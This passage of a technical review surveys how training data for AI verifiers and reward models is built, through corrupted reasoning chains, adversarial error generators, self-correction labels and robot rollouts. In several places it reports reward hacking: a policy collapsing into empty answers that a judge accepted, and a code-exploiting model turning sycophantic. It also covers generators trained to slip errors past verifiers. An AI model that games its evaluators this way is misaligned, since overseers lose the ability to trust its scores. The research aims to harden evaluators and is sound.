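A verifier can reject the crude edit in the last column without doing any subtraction, because line 3 starts from 150 when line 2 ended at 140. A language model that makes this error will usually carry the 140 forward, so a verifier that relies on the mismatch will miss it. In the recomputed version, the arithmetic in lines 3 and 4 is correct, so the verifier has to find the error in line 2.

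This difference disappears if training stops at the first error, because both corrupted solutions are identical up to line 2. Chi and Wang train on the whole chain and label the corrupted step and everything after it as wrong, so the later lines affect what their verifier learns.

About a fifth of the 20,000 training chains contain a structural error instead of a false conclusion. The error may be a one-way rule applied backwards, circular reasoning, a repeated step or a fact used before it is established. In one example, about a baker called Monkey Buns, the corrupted chain omits a necessary line but still reaches the right conclusion. Such examples can teach a verifier that reasoning can be incomplete even when its conclusion is correct.

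These labels may also make the verifier too strict, so that it wrongly flags solutions that are merely terse or repetitive. The missing fact about Monkey Buns follows from what comes before, so a reader could supply it, and repeating a valid step is clumsy but not illogical.

### Results in logic and mathematics

Chi and Wang tested their verifiers by having a language model write eight solutions to each problem. Each verifier scored every solution by its weakest step and picked the highest-scoring one. The table shows average accuracy over seven logic and language-reasoning benchmarks.

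| Method of choosing among eight solutions | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model as verifier | 0.528 | 0.567 |
| Best competing verifier | 0.575 | 0.610 |
| Verifier trained on corrupted chains | 0.591 | 0.615 |

The verifier clearly improves on the base models, but its lead over the best competitor is small, especially for Qwen. The comparison with majority voting, which picks the most common answer, is also uncertain. Chi and Wang report a voting average of 0.574 for Llama, but the seven scores they list average 0.609, which would beat their verifier. For Qwen, voting averages 0.540. Always picking the best of Qwen's eight solutions would score 0.800, so the verifier still misses most of the possible improvement.

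More data helped, as the Llama verifier averaged only 0.545 when trained on 5,000 corrupted chains instead of 20,000. But Chi and Wang didn't train a verifier on crude edits for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from recomputing the later steps.

The training transferred only weakly to mathematics. ProcessBench contains mathematical solutions in which people marked the first wrong step, if there was one. Its F1 score combines the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier finds that step with the share of correct solutions it passes. On a scale from 0 to 100, the Llama model's average F1 score rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 chains and to 19.2 with 20,000. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 73.5 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a verifier trained on mathematics.

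Formal logic can help train verifiers for mathematics in other ways. In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had language models attempt formal problems and used theorem provers to label the models' errors. Training on these labels raised the chance that a verifier ranks a random correct step above a random wrong one on ProcessBench, from 67% to 77% for Llama and from 76% to 86% for Qwen. But half of the training steps came from proofs about mathematical word problems, so the better transfer may be due more to the subject than to the use of real errors.

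### Errors that pass a calculator

Many language models now leave calculations to software, which removes most arithmetic errors. The remaining errors tend to be correct calculations of the wrong thing. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (Zi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) generates errors of this kind. GPT-5.2 proposes swapping a formula for another from the same field, or a quantity for another in the same units, such as initial velocity for final velocity. A solver then recalculates the step so the arithmetic and units are still correct.

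In the cup problem, this might produce 180 − 15 = 165, which subtracts the cups in one box instead of the broken cups. The arithmetic is correct, so checking it with a calculator would not reveal the error. Zi and colleagues pair 140,000 correct steps with the same number of corrupted ones and train the verifier to score the correct step higher by a margin of 0.5. In use, a program first rejects steps with bad arithmetic or units, and the verifier scores only the remaining steps.

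The solver guarantees that the calculation is correct, but whether the step is wrong for the problem depends on GPT-5.2's judgement. Zi and colleagues suggest that a script could make random swaps without a language model, but some swaps might produce a harmless extra calculation, which would then be mislabelled as an error.

Agrawal and colleagues create wrong steps without changing any text. They take a later line from a correct solution and label it wrong at an earlier point. After 12 × 15 = 180, for example, the line 150 ÷ 2 = 75 comes too soon, because the solution hasn't yet found that 150 cups remain. This method expanded their training set from about 26,000 pairs of steps to 220,000. The larger set, a loss that compares steps in pairs, and a gradual increase in difficulty together cut false acceptance on PRMBench from 69% to 47%. The labels again assume that skipping ahead is an error,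 which may not suit a capable model that does two steps at once.

### Shortcuts in corrupted text

A verifier can learn to spot artificial errors by the traces that editing leaves, such as mismatched numbers or a change in style. Style changes are particularly likely when one language model writes the error into another's solution. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, prompted language models to write realistic mistakes, but the models often wrote that they were making a mistake or produced one that looked implausible.

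Few studies have measured these shortcuts directly. Agrawal and colleagues warn that altered steps can contain superficial clues, and Kamoi and colleagues call such errors artificial and unnatural, but neither group measures the effect.

There is better evidence that verifiers rely on whether a solution looks consistent. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed the question and had a verifier score the solution alone. When the verifier saw the question, using it to choose among 16 solutions raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 64.4% to 66.5%. Without the question, accuracy was still 66.1%, so the verifier must have been choosing largely on the basis of the solution's own text. Scores changed more when the researchers instead altered the numbers in the question, which they take as further evidence of reliance on consistency.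 That result is weaker evidence, because a solution to the original question really is wrong for the altered one.

*EST-PRM* (2026) tested five public verifiers on 4,687 solutions, with edits that didn't change whether a solution was correct. Math-Shepherd and Skywork-PRM were most sensitive to the position of a step, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and DeepSeek-PRM were most sensitive to added steps. So surface features affect the scores of verifiers in ordinary use, regardless of their training data.

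The kind of error also matters. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) inserted omissions, contradictions and fabrications into reasoning, and both people and language models had the most trouble with omissions, which leave no false line to find. Missing prerequisites make up only 4.3% of the errors in Chi and Wang's training set.

Wu and colleagues made the most direct measurement, although they trained language models to catch their own errors instead of training a separate verifier. The tasks were four-digit multiplication and small Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the training solutions, they inserted one to four wrong steps, each followed by an admission of the mistake and the correct step. They then gave the trained models solutions that ended in an error and checked whether the next line contained such an admission. Some of these errors came from the program that had inserted the training errors,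 and others came from a copy of the model trained only on clean solutions.

| Model and task | Injected errors recognised | Model-made errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the drop in multiplication to the way real errors depend on context. A model tends to make mistakes where its own calculation is unreliable, whereas the program inserts errors at random places. Missing types of error can't easily explain the drop, because when the researchers generated 10,000 artificial errors at the point where a model had gone wrong, at least one matched the model's mistake exactly in over 95% of cases.

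A separate verifier might do better, since it may not share the weakness that caused the error. Qwen2.5, for instance, corrected only 40% of the model-made multiplication errors, and in a quarter of its failures it repeated the wrong step. The result is still a strong reason not to judge a verifier by how well it detects the kind of errors it trained on.

### Solutions that correct themselves

Suppose a model incorrectly writes 180 − 30 = 140, continues to 70, then checks its work and finishes with 75. Most training data cannot record that the solution recovered. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) labels each solution with the position of its first wrong step, because what counts as correct can become ambiguous after that. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), annotated solutions in practice end at the first wrong step. *The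 Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) builds this convention into its definition of eₜ, which is 1 when the first t steps contain an error and 0 otherwise. It follows that eₜ₊₁ ≥ eₜ, so a solution that goes wrong can never count as right again.

This is the reverse of the problem with time-based progress labels, which can never fall.

The convention works well for short solutions by models that rarely correct their own errors. It also shows clearly whether anything has gone wrong so far. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) presents its verifier's consistently low scores after the first error as a strength. But newer reasoning models often check and revise their work, and a verifier trained this way may score their corrections as further mistakes.

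*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two sets of solutions that all had correct final answers. Every step was correct in one set, while in the other the model made a mistake and then corrected it.

| Verifier | Accepted when every step was correct | Accepted after a self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
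| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

MathShepherd's false alarm rate rose from 21% to 73%. All three verifiers did worse on the corrected solutions, though these were probably also longer, which may explain part of the decline in performance.

Yang and colleagues propose two rules for labelling steps after an error. A step that builds on the error is labelled wrong, even if its own arithmetic is right. A step that corrects the error or starts a new, valid approach is labelled correct. The table compares these labels with the first-error convention and with judging each line separately, as Kamoi and colleagues do in formal logic.

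| Line | No error so far | Each line separately | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 15 = 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 180 − 30 = 140 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 140 ÷ 2 = 70 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Check: 180 − 30 is 150 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 150 ÷ 2 = 75 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Better labels don't help if combining the step scores discards the information they add. All three columns contain a 0, so a perfect verifier that scores a solution by its weakest step, or by the product of its step scores, will reject this one under any of the three conventions. Yang and colleagues use the score of the last step, so a solution can still be accepted if it recovers from an earlier error.

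They had OpenAI's o1 apply the rules, and human reviewers accepted 96% of its judgements. A 7-billion-parameter verifier trained on the labels reached an F1 score of 0.83 at classifying individual steps, compared with 0.77 for the best alternative. When used to select one of 64 solutions to each problem in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, it selected a correct solution 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the next best verifier.

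There is weaker evidence that the labels after the first error caused this improvement. A verifier trained on the same solutions without those labels reached 78.0% accuracy on MATH500, compared with 79.2% for one trained on the full labels (both used a smaller training set). When the researchers added more solutions to make up for the lost labels, the difference on MATH500 disappeared. On the 30-problem 2024 AIME, the verifier trained on the full labels still led by two problems. Most of the benefit may therefore come from getting more labels out of each solution. This comparison only measured how well the verifiers chose final answers, so it doesn't show which one scores corrections more accurately.

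Self-correction also affects labels that come from sampling. A common method uses a language model to continue from a step several times, and marks the step correct if any continuation reaches the right answer. If the model goes back and fixes 140, this method marks the faulty subtraction correct. Xie and colleagues used another language model to look for continuations that explicitly revise the step, and stopped counting those as successes. In one setting, this raised the labels' F1 score against human judgements from 0.52 to 0.69. Training on the corrected labels raised a verifier's average on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.3.

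### Right answers from bad reasoning

A step verifier should be able to reject bad reasoning that reaches the right answer. In *Towards Generalizable Reasoning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two step verifiers for this ability on mathematics and programming problems. People, helped by arithmetic checkers and code execution, judged the reasoning separately from the answer. The verifiers' scores followed the correctness of the answer much more closely than the validity of the reasoning. Lucky guesses scored about as high as good solutions, and mostly sound solutions with a wrong answer scored almost as low as thoroughly bad ones.

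The high scores for lucky guesses are more worrying than the low scores for nearly correct solutions. The low scores can be appropriate, since a single wrong step is enough to ruin the answer, and a verifier that judges a solution by its weakest step should reject it.

How often lucky guesses occur depends on the task. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that correct answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare on MATH-500, where a model is unlikely to guess the right number, but common when models had to choose the better of two responses and explain why. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a correct choice with a flawed explanation 26% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 34%, and a smaller specialised model 44%. For tasks like these, a verifier needs examples with right answers and wrong reasoning. Chi and Wang's structural errors can supply some, but changing a number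 and recomputing the rest usually changes the answer too.

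## Errors written by a model trained to fool the evaluator

A fixed corruption rule keeps producing the same kinds of error after the verifier has learned to catch them, and those examples then teach the verifier almost nothing. Under the cross-entropy loss, a wrong step that the verifier scores 0.01 adds −log(0.99) ≈ 0.01 to the loss, while one that it scores 0.9 adds −log(0.1) ≈ 2.3. Adversarial training searches for wrong steps that the verifier scores highly. A generator earns a reward when the verifier accepts one of its errors, the verifier trains on those errors, and the generator then has to find new ones.

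### A game between two models

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, apply this idea to step verifiers and call their method APRM. Both players start as Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model. The generator receives a correct step from a reference solution and rewrites it. The verifier receives the question, the solution so far and the rewritten step, and classifies the step as correct or wrong. A program with access to the original step decides whether the rewritten one really is wrong, and both players receive rewards:

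| Rewritten step | Verifier's verdict | Generator's reward | Verifier's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Still correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Still correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

In the cup problem, the generator might begin by changing 180 − 30 = 150 to 180 − 30 = 140. Once the verifier rejects such slips, the generator gets no reward for them and does better by subtracting the wrong quantity, as in 180 − 15 = 165.

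One of the paper's examples shows this progression. A die has the faces 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8. If the first roll is odd, the odd faces double, and if it is even, the even faces halve. The task is to find the probability that the second roll shows a 2. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later it correctly found a probability of 1/3 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but averaged them to get 1/4. The first roll is odd with a probability of only 1/3, so the correct answer is (1/3 × 1/3) + (2/3 × 1/6) = 2/9.

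The rewards also discourage some subtle errors. If a share w of the generator's rewrites are wrong and the verifier accepts a share f of those, the generator's average reward is wf − (1 − w). A crude error that the verifier always catches gets a reward of 0. A subtle edit that the verifier always accepts, but that makes the step wrong only 40% of the time, gets an average of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

### Checking that the step is wrong

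The program first checks that the rewrite is a close variant of the original. The rewrite must be between half and twice the original's length, have a cosine similarity to it of 0.5 to 0.9, and differ from it in at most 35% of its characters. The program then compares the two steps' algebra and numerical values where it can, and checks for illegal operations, inconsistent units and misused variables.

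Relying on a single reference step can mislabel a valid alternative as an error, just as relying on an incomplete list of correct solutions can. If the reference step divides 150 cups between two shops (150 ÷ 2 = 75), a rewrite that first counts the packs of five (150 ÷ 5 = 30) is also correct, but its different value counts as evidence of an error.

Adversarial training makes labelling mistakes more harmful. The generator earns a reward when the verifier accepts a step that the program labelled wrong, and a good verifier accepts most steps that are really correct. Suppose 5% of the steps labelled wrong are really correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of these and 10% of the real errors. Out of 1,000 steps labelled wrong, the generator earns a reward for 45 correct steps and 95 errors, so 32% of its rewards come from bad labels. If the verifier improves and accepts only 2% of real errors,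 that share rises to 70%. The generator then learns mainly to exploit the program's mistakes, and the verifier learns to reject good steps.

### Keeping the game stable

Two models that keep adapting to each other may never settle. Suppose one player chooses x to make the product xy small, while the other chooses y to make it large. The balance point is (0, 0), but if both take ordinary gradient steps of size η, each step multiplies their distance from it by √(1 + η²), and they spiral outwards. APRM instead uses optimistic gradient descent–ascent:

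z₍t+1₎ = z₍t₎ − η(2F(z₍t₎) − F(z₍t−1₎))

Here z contains both players' parameters and F contains the gradients of their losses. Subtracting the previous gradient partly accounts for the other player's next move, and for small η the players' parameters in this example spiral inwards.

Juneja and colleagues add a penalty for moving far from the starting model and a bonus for varied output (an entropy bonus). The generator and verifier take turns training, each for five updates while the other stays fixed. Half of the verifier's training examples are correct reference steps. The rest come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the verifier can still detect old errors.

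They also prove that training converges to an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone. But the proof assumes that making each player's objective well behaved also makes the whole game well behaved, which isn't true in general. They also don't claim to reach the equilibrium in practice.

In ablations with GPT-OSS-20B solving problems from three benchmarks, the full method averaged 84.7%, compared with 80.4% without the entropy bonus, 78.7% without the optimistic updates, and 77.9% without either. ReST-MCTS, a competing verifier trained on a fixed dataset, averaged 81.3%. Training on adversarial errors therefore seems to work worse than training on a good fixed dataset unless the adversarial training is carefully stabilised.

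### What APRM gained

Juneja and colleagues used the verifier to guide four language models, which could attempt each step up to five times. They report that APRM raised accuracy by an average of 3.4 percentage points over ReST-MCTS, the strongest trained baseline, and by 5.3 points on JEEBench, whose problems differ from those used in training.

Their individual results support smaller gains. Simple averages over the four models are:

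| Benchmark | APRM's gain over ReST-MCTS, percentage points |
|---|---|
| MATH500 | −0.9 |
| JEEBench | +3.1 |
| OlympiadBench | +5.2 |
| AIME25 | +2.6 |
| AMC | +1.6 |
| All five | +2.3 |

The reported 5.3 may actually be the figure for OlympiadBench. APRM did slightly worse on MATH500, the only benchmark drawn from the same source as the training problems. It gained on the other four, which fits the theory that varied errors help most on unfamiliar problems. It gained 1.2 to 1.7 points on SciBench, a set of university science questions.

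For two of the four models, the results also include a baseline labelled "Hard Neg.", which appears to use difficult errors without an adapting generator. APRM beat it by 3.3 and 5.6 points. This comparison is the most relevant for judging how much adaptation helps, although the two methods may differ in other ways.

These figures measure how often the guided model solved the problem, so they don't show how many wrong steps the verifier accepted. On a sample of steps labelled by people, APRM had higher precision and recall than the other verifiers tested.

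### A critic trained by self-play

*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar game but a different source of labels. The generator chooses one of five types of error and rewrites a correct step to introduce it. A language model then tries to finish the solution several times from each version of the step. The pair enters the game only if at least 75% of the attempts from the original step reach the right answer and none from the rewritten step do. The critic then writes an analysis of the rewritten step and gives a verdict.

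Checking the rewritten step doesn't require a reference solution, so a valid alternative can pass as correct. But an unusual correct step can still look wrong if the model struggles to continue from it. If each attempt has a 30% chance of succeeding, four attempts will all fail 24% of the time. The rule also discards errors that the model sometimes corrects, so the critic is trained on few of the mistakes that the model is likely to recover from.

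The table compares the critic before the game with the critic after each round.

| Test set | Stage | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Before | 25.8% | 32.2% |
| | Round 1 | 13.9% | 40.6% |
| | Round 2 | 23.1% | 25.2% |
| DeltaBench | Before | 36.0% | 54.1% |
| | Round 1 | 50.7% | 31.6% |
| | Round 2 | 47.2% | 31.8% |

Average accuracy improved on both test sets, but mostly because the critic raised fewer false alarms. False acceptance barely fell on PRM800K and rose on DeltaBench, which contains long solutions by reasoning models. The game used only short solutions, so the critic may not have learned what errors look like in long ones.

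The generator and critic also had to be well matched. In the second round, only 13.2% of the updated generator's errors got past the updated critic, and training on data from that pairing lowered accuracy on a third test set, ProcessBench, from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues instead paired the updated generator with the original critic, and 32.5% of its errors got past. Training on the errors from both rounds then raised accuracy to 77.7%.

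### Adversarial responses for preference models

A preference reward model scores whole responses and learns from pairs in which people preferred one response to the other. There is often no reference answer, so Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model to label the errors. Their generator writes a complete response. If the target model's score r₁ is above its average for ordinary responses to the same prompt, the generator's reward is

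r₁ − λr₂

where r₂ is the second model's score and λ is around 10. Otherwise it receives a large penalty. A response with scores of 1 and −2 earns 21, while one that both models score 2 earns −18. The generator therefore looks for responses that the target overrates and the second model strongly dislikes.

Disagreement between reward models is a poor guide to the quality of ordinary responses, with a correlation of −0.05 in a simulated test. The correlation was −0.70 among the generator's responses, where the models disagreed much more. People also compared about 50 pairs of responses for each of three leading reward models. They judged the response favoured by the target model to be worse in 100%, 83% and 79% of pairs, so the labels were mostly but not always correct.

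Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 such responses to the original training data, each paired with an ordinary response labeled as better, and retrain the target. Before retraining, the generator fooled the target on every test prompt in the simulated setting. After two rounds of retraining, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained with the retrained reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with the original. The whole process took about three times as much computing as standard training.

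### Judges retrained on empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered the weakness they set out to fix in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* while training a policy with rewards from a judge that compared each response with a reference answer. The policy collapsed into writing very short responses that contained no solution, and the judge kept accepting them.

Their remedy doesn't require training a generator. They had a language model answer 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each response, and labelled it incorrect. They then trained a new judge on these examples and 160,000 ordinary ones. The first sentence usually introduces the solution without giving an answer, but on an easy question it might contain the answer, which would make the label false.

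To test the judges, Zhao and colleagues submitted ten responses with no useful content to questions from five benchmarks.

| Judge, all based on the same 7-billion-parameter model | Average false acceptance | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Ordinary examples only | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Ordinary and truncated examples | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Most of the average improvement came from ordinary labelled examples, but the truncated ones greatly reduced the worst case. The judge didn't simply become stricter, since its agreement with people, corrected for chance, was 0.90 with the truncated examples and 0.91 without them. None of these tests trained a policy against this judge.

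### Settling on a few tricks

A generator that can reliably fool the evaluator with one kind of error can earn high reward without producing other kinds. Juneja and colleagues penalise the generator for moving away from its starting model, and they prove that this penalty keeps the probability of every output above zero. But the formula behind this guarantee also multiplies an output's probability by exp(V/τ), where V is its expected reward and τ is the strength of the penalty. At their setting of τ = 0.01, earning 0.1 more than another error multiplies an error's relative probability by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. In practice, the entropy bonus and limited training probably do more than this guarantee to keep the errors varied.

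Bukharin and colleagues found that adding more than about 1,000 adversarial responses made the resulting policies worse, which they attribute to a lack of variety. Their generator also can't find errors that both reward models share.

Protection against one kind of error may not carry over to another. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained reward models on several kinds of altered text. Training on responses with irrelevant sentences inserted cut the success rate of that attack from 2.33% to 0.03%, but attacks that swapped words for plausible alternatives still succeeded 97.7% of the time, down from 99.3%. Combining four kinds of training helped more broadly, but word swaps still succeeded 97.0% of the time. These rates are high partly because the attacks could make hundreds of rounds of edits. The combined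 training raised the average number of rounds needed from 49 to 83.

APRM's remaining errors show a similar gap. It accepted solutions that used a theorem without meeting its conditions, such as one that applied the alternating series test to a series whose terms don't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator was too small to write such errors. The labelling program could also be responsible, because they list a check for theorem conditions without explaining how a program would do it.

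### Whether policies make the same errors

A generator finds errors that the current verifier accepts, and these may differ from the errors a policy makes. APRM's generator makes small edits to reference steps, whereas a policy writes its own solution and may go wrong from the start. The generator could therefore produce errors that no policy would make.

Tamber and colleagues argue that training a policy against the evaluator is also a search for the evaluator's errors. The collapse that led Zhao and colleagues to retrain their judge is a clear example. The policy and the model trained to fool the evaluator are under the same selection pressure, so training the evaluator against the second model in advance should remove some of the errors that the policy would otherwise find. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*,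 found that a model trained to exploit rewards for code also became more sycophantic (more inclined to flatter or agree). This suggests that different exploits can have something in common.

Results from policy training partly support the reply. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of evaluator errors, describes a judge hardened on inputs found by an automated search. Across ten training runs, the average number of false acceptances fell from 655 to 42. But a fresh search found inputs that the hardened judges still accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, scored by a language-model judge, policies trained with hardened reward models won only slightly more comparisons than they lost, for example 46.3% to 42.6%, with the rest tied.

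Policies don't find every weakness. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers gave judges eight biases, policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. In another experiment, only five of ten runs against the same judge collapsed. A policy also earns rewards for real successes, so it may improve without finding an error that a dedicated generator would reach quickly.

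The reply is therefore fairly strong when the evaluator is used to train a policy, and much weaker when it only monitors or filters a fixed policy. A fixed policy doesn't adapt to the evaluator, so its ordinary mistakes matter more than the most deceptive ones.

Another option is to use the policy as the generator. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) traces this approach to generative adversarial imitation learning, in which an evaluator learns to distinguish expert demonstrations from the policy's behaviour, and the policy learns to make them indistinguishable. The evaluator therefore trains on what the policy does. But the labels record only whether the expert or the policy produced the behaviour, so the policy's successes get the same negative label as its failures. These bad labels become more common as the policy improves.

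## Collecting and labelling the failures a policy really makes

Running a policy produces real failures without the need to write a script or train a generator. These failures differ from invented ones because the policy reacts to its own mistakes. Each reaction can lead to a scene further from the demonstrations, where another mistake is more likely. In *RoboFailAtlas*, 20,512 failed attempts contain 26,843 separate failure events. Some are errors that few people would think to script, such as closing the gripper too early and continuing towards the object with it shut.

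The failures also change as the policy improves. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to assemble cardboard boxes, and most of the remaining failures came from running out of time. An evaluator trained only on an early policy's dropped boxes would have been trained on few failures of that kind.

### The training loop

Amin and colleagues, at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, repeated four steps:

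1. Run the policy and label each attempt as a success or a failure. On some attempts, a person takes over to correct mistakes.
2. Train the evaluator on all the attempts so far.
3. Use the evaluator to mark each recorded action as good or bad, and retrain the policy with these marks as an extra input.
4. Run the new policy with the input set to "good", and start again.

For folding T-shirts and shorts, each round used 300 attempts without human corrections. Two rounds raised the number of successful folds per hour by about 50%. For box assembly, each round used 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them. Hourly output fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second. In a stricter test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which the original policy often folded it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded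 97% of the time.

These results show that the loop works, but not how much the evaluator contributes. Two other ways of training a policy on the same attempts produced far fewer folds per hour, so the results depend a lot on how the policy uses the scores.

### Spreading a final label over time

A label at the end of an attempt doesn't show which moment went wrong. Amin and colleagues turn it into a target for every moment by counting −1 for each remaining step and adding a large penalty if the attempt fails. They rescale the totals to lie between −1 and 0. If every attempt succeeded, this would be another time-based label, measuring only the number of steps left. When some attempts fail, the evaluator's estimate also reflects how often a scene leads to failure, because it learns the average target for each scene.

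Suppose the longest cup attempt takes 100 steps. Each moment of a successful attempt gets minus the number of steps left divided by 100, and every moment of a failed attempt gets −1. With the cup in the air, 95% of attempts succeed and need 20 more steps, so the average score is 0.95 × (−0.2) + 0.05 × (−1) = −0.24. After a drop, 75% succeed and need 60 more steps, so the average score is 0.75 × (−0.6) + 0.25 × (−1) = −0.70. The score falls when the cup is dropped, even though nobody marked the drop.

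The averaging works only if many attempts pass through similar scenes. In a single failed attempt, a perfect grasp gets the same label as the drop that follows it.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, estimate the probability of success directly and pass the final label backwards one frame at a time. The target for the last frame is 1 or 0. For every earlier frame, it is the prediction of a slowly updated copy of the evaluator that also sees the next frame. This relies on the identity

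p_t = E[p₍t+1₎ | frames up to t]

If a robot has a 90% chance of holding on to the cup, and its chance of success is 95% when it does and 30% when it drops the cup, its overall chance of success beforehand is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.885. Wu and colleagues use this probability minus one, p − 1, as the reward, so a policy can't earn more by taking longer.

Each attempt still needs a final label. A simulator can supply it automatically, and a pretrained model may be able to do so for real robots. *TOPReward* reports that a vision-language model with no reward training ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 96.5% of the time on 279 robot attempts. But turning its scores into labels requires a threshold, and an evaluator trained on those labels will tend to learn their errors.

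Pairing successes with failures also turns final labels into preferences. Ten successes and 30 failures at the same task give 300 pairs, and the evaluator learns to score the success in each pair higher. Nobody has to judge how much progress the failures made, so *ROBOMETER* can use failed recordings without progress labels. A person can also compare two failures that final labels treat as equal, such as a near miss and a robot that never moved. Preferences don't show where the mistake happened, and in Nie and colleagues' experiment, a policy trained with them was no better than one trained with time labels alone.

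### Human labels for each step

People can locate a mistake directly. The best-known example is PRM800K, a dataset that OpenAI researchers introduced in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023). People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 worked solutions as correct, wrong or ambiguous, and few of the solutions are correct throughout. One language model wrote all the solutions, so they contain on-policy failures for that model but not for the many others that researchers have since paired with the dataset.

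Labelling obvious errors would have wasted much of this effort, so Lightman and colleagues chose "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which their current verifier rated highly despite their wrong final answers. The verifier had to be wrong about at least one step in each.

They measured the benefit by using their large verifier in place of human labellers and training smaller verifiers on its judgements. Most of the solutions selected for labelling were convincing wrong answers, and the rest were the most convincing of those left over. They estimated that selecting solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a random solution. They also tried using new labels to retrain the verifier that selected the solutions, but this was unstable for reasons they couldn't identify, and the results were no better.

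In a controlled comparison on the same solutions, labels on each step produced better verifiers than labels on the final answer at every dataset size. The human labellers stopped at the first wrong step, partly to limit the cost of labelling. If the final answer is hard to check, a labeller has to find that step anyway to know the solution is wrong.

### Estimating a step from repeated completions

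A language model can replace the labeller by repeatedly completing the solution from a given step. If 3 of 8 completions reach the right answer, the estimated chance of success from that step is 3/8 = 0.375. The common rule is to accept the step if any completion succeeds. Xie and colleagues corrected labels produced by this rule.

If the step is 180 − 30 = 140 and the three successful completions corrected 140 to 150, the rule misses the error. Even if each completion has only a 10% chance of correcting the error, the chance that at least one of eight does is 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%.

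The opposite mistake happens on hard problems, where every completion from a correct step may fail.

Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, found both kinds of noise when they compared estimates from four models with human labels. Models tended to flag errors too early on questions they rarely solved. A stronger model often flagged them too late on questions it usually solved, apparently because it could repair the mistake, but its estimates on those questions were usually close to the true position.

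Their correction divides the estimate c by the model's success rate on the question from scratch, s:

corrected label = min(c/s, 1)

It applies from two steps before the first step with no successful completions. Earlier steps count as correct. If the model solves the cup problem 75% of the time, the labels might be:

| Line | Completions that succeed | Common rule | Corrected label |
|---|---|---|---|
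| 12 × 15 = 180 | 6 of 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 180 − 30 = 140 | 3 of 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 140 ÷ 2 = 70 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |

The wrong subtraction still gets half credit, but the verifier no longer learns that it is certainly correct.

At eight completions per step, a ten-step solution requires 80 completions. To save computing, Ding and colleagues estimated labels only for wrong-answer solutions to questions the model usually solved. They accepted right-answer solutions to such questions without checking the steps, so they also accepted some lucky guesses.

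A verifier trained on 197,000 of these examples scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for one trained on PRM800K, which has human labels. Its advantage came from easy problems, such as grade-school ones, where it scored 80.9 against 68.2. On olympiad problems it scored lower, 45.9 against 50.7, and passed only 48% of correct solutions, while the other verifier passed 87%. The correction may therefore leave too many false alarms on hard problems, although the two training sets differ in other ways.

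Ding and colleagues also report a rise from 19.9 to 59.1, but this doesn't measure the benefit of correcting the labels, because the lower score came from a language model prompted to find errors without this training. In their ablations, both parts of the correction helped, and a verifier trained without the correction soon overfitted to the noise.

This method requires returning to exactly the same point many times. A simulator can do that, but nobody can repeatedly return a real falling cup to the same point in its fall. Evaluators for real robots have to average over similar moments from different attempts instead.

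### Treating every rollout as a failure

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduces VICE, a method that needs no labels for the policy's attempts. A person supplies examples of the desired outcome, such as images of the cup in the box. A classifier learns to separate these from everything the current policy does, and the policy trains on the classifier's score. Both steps then repeat with new rollouts.

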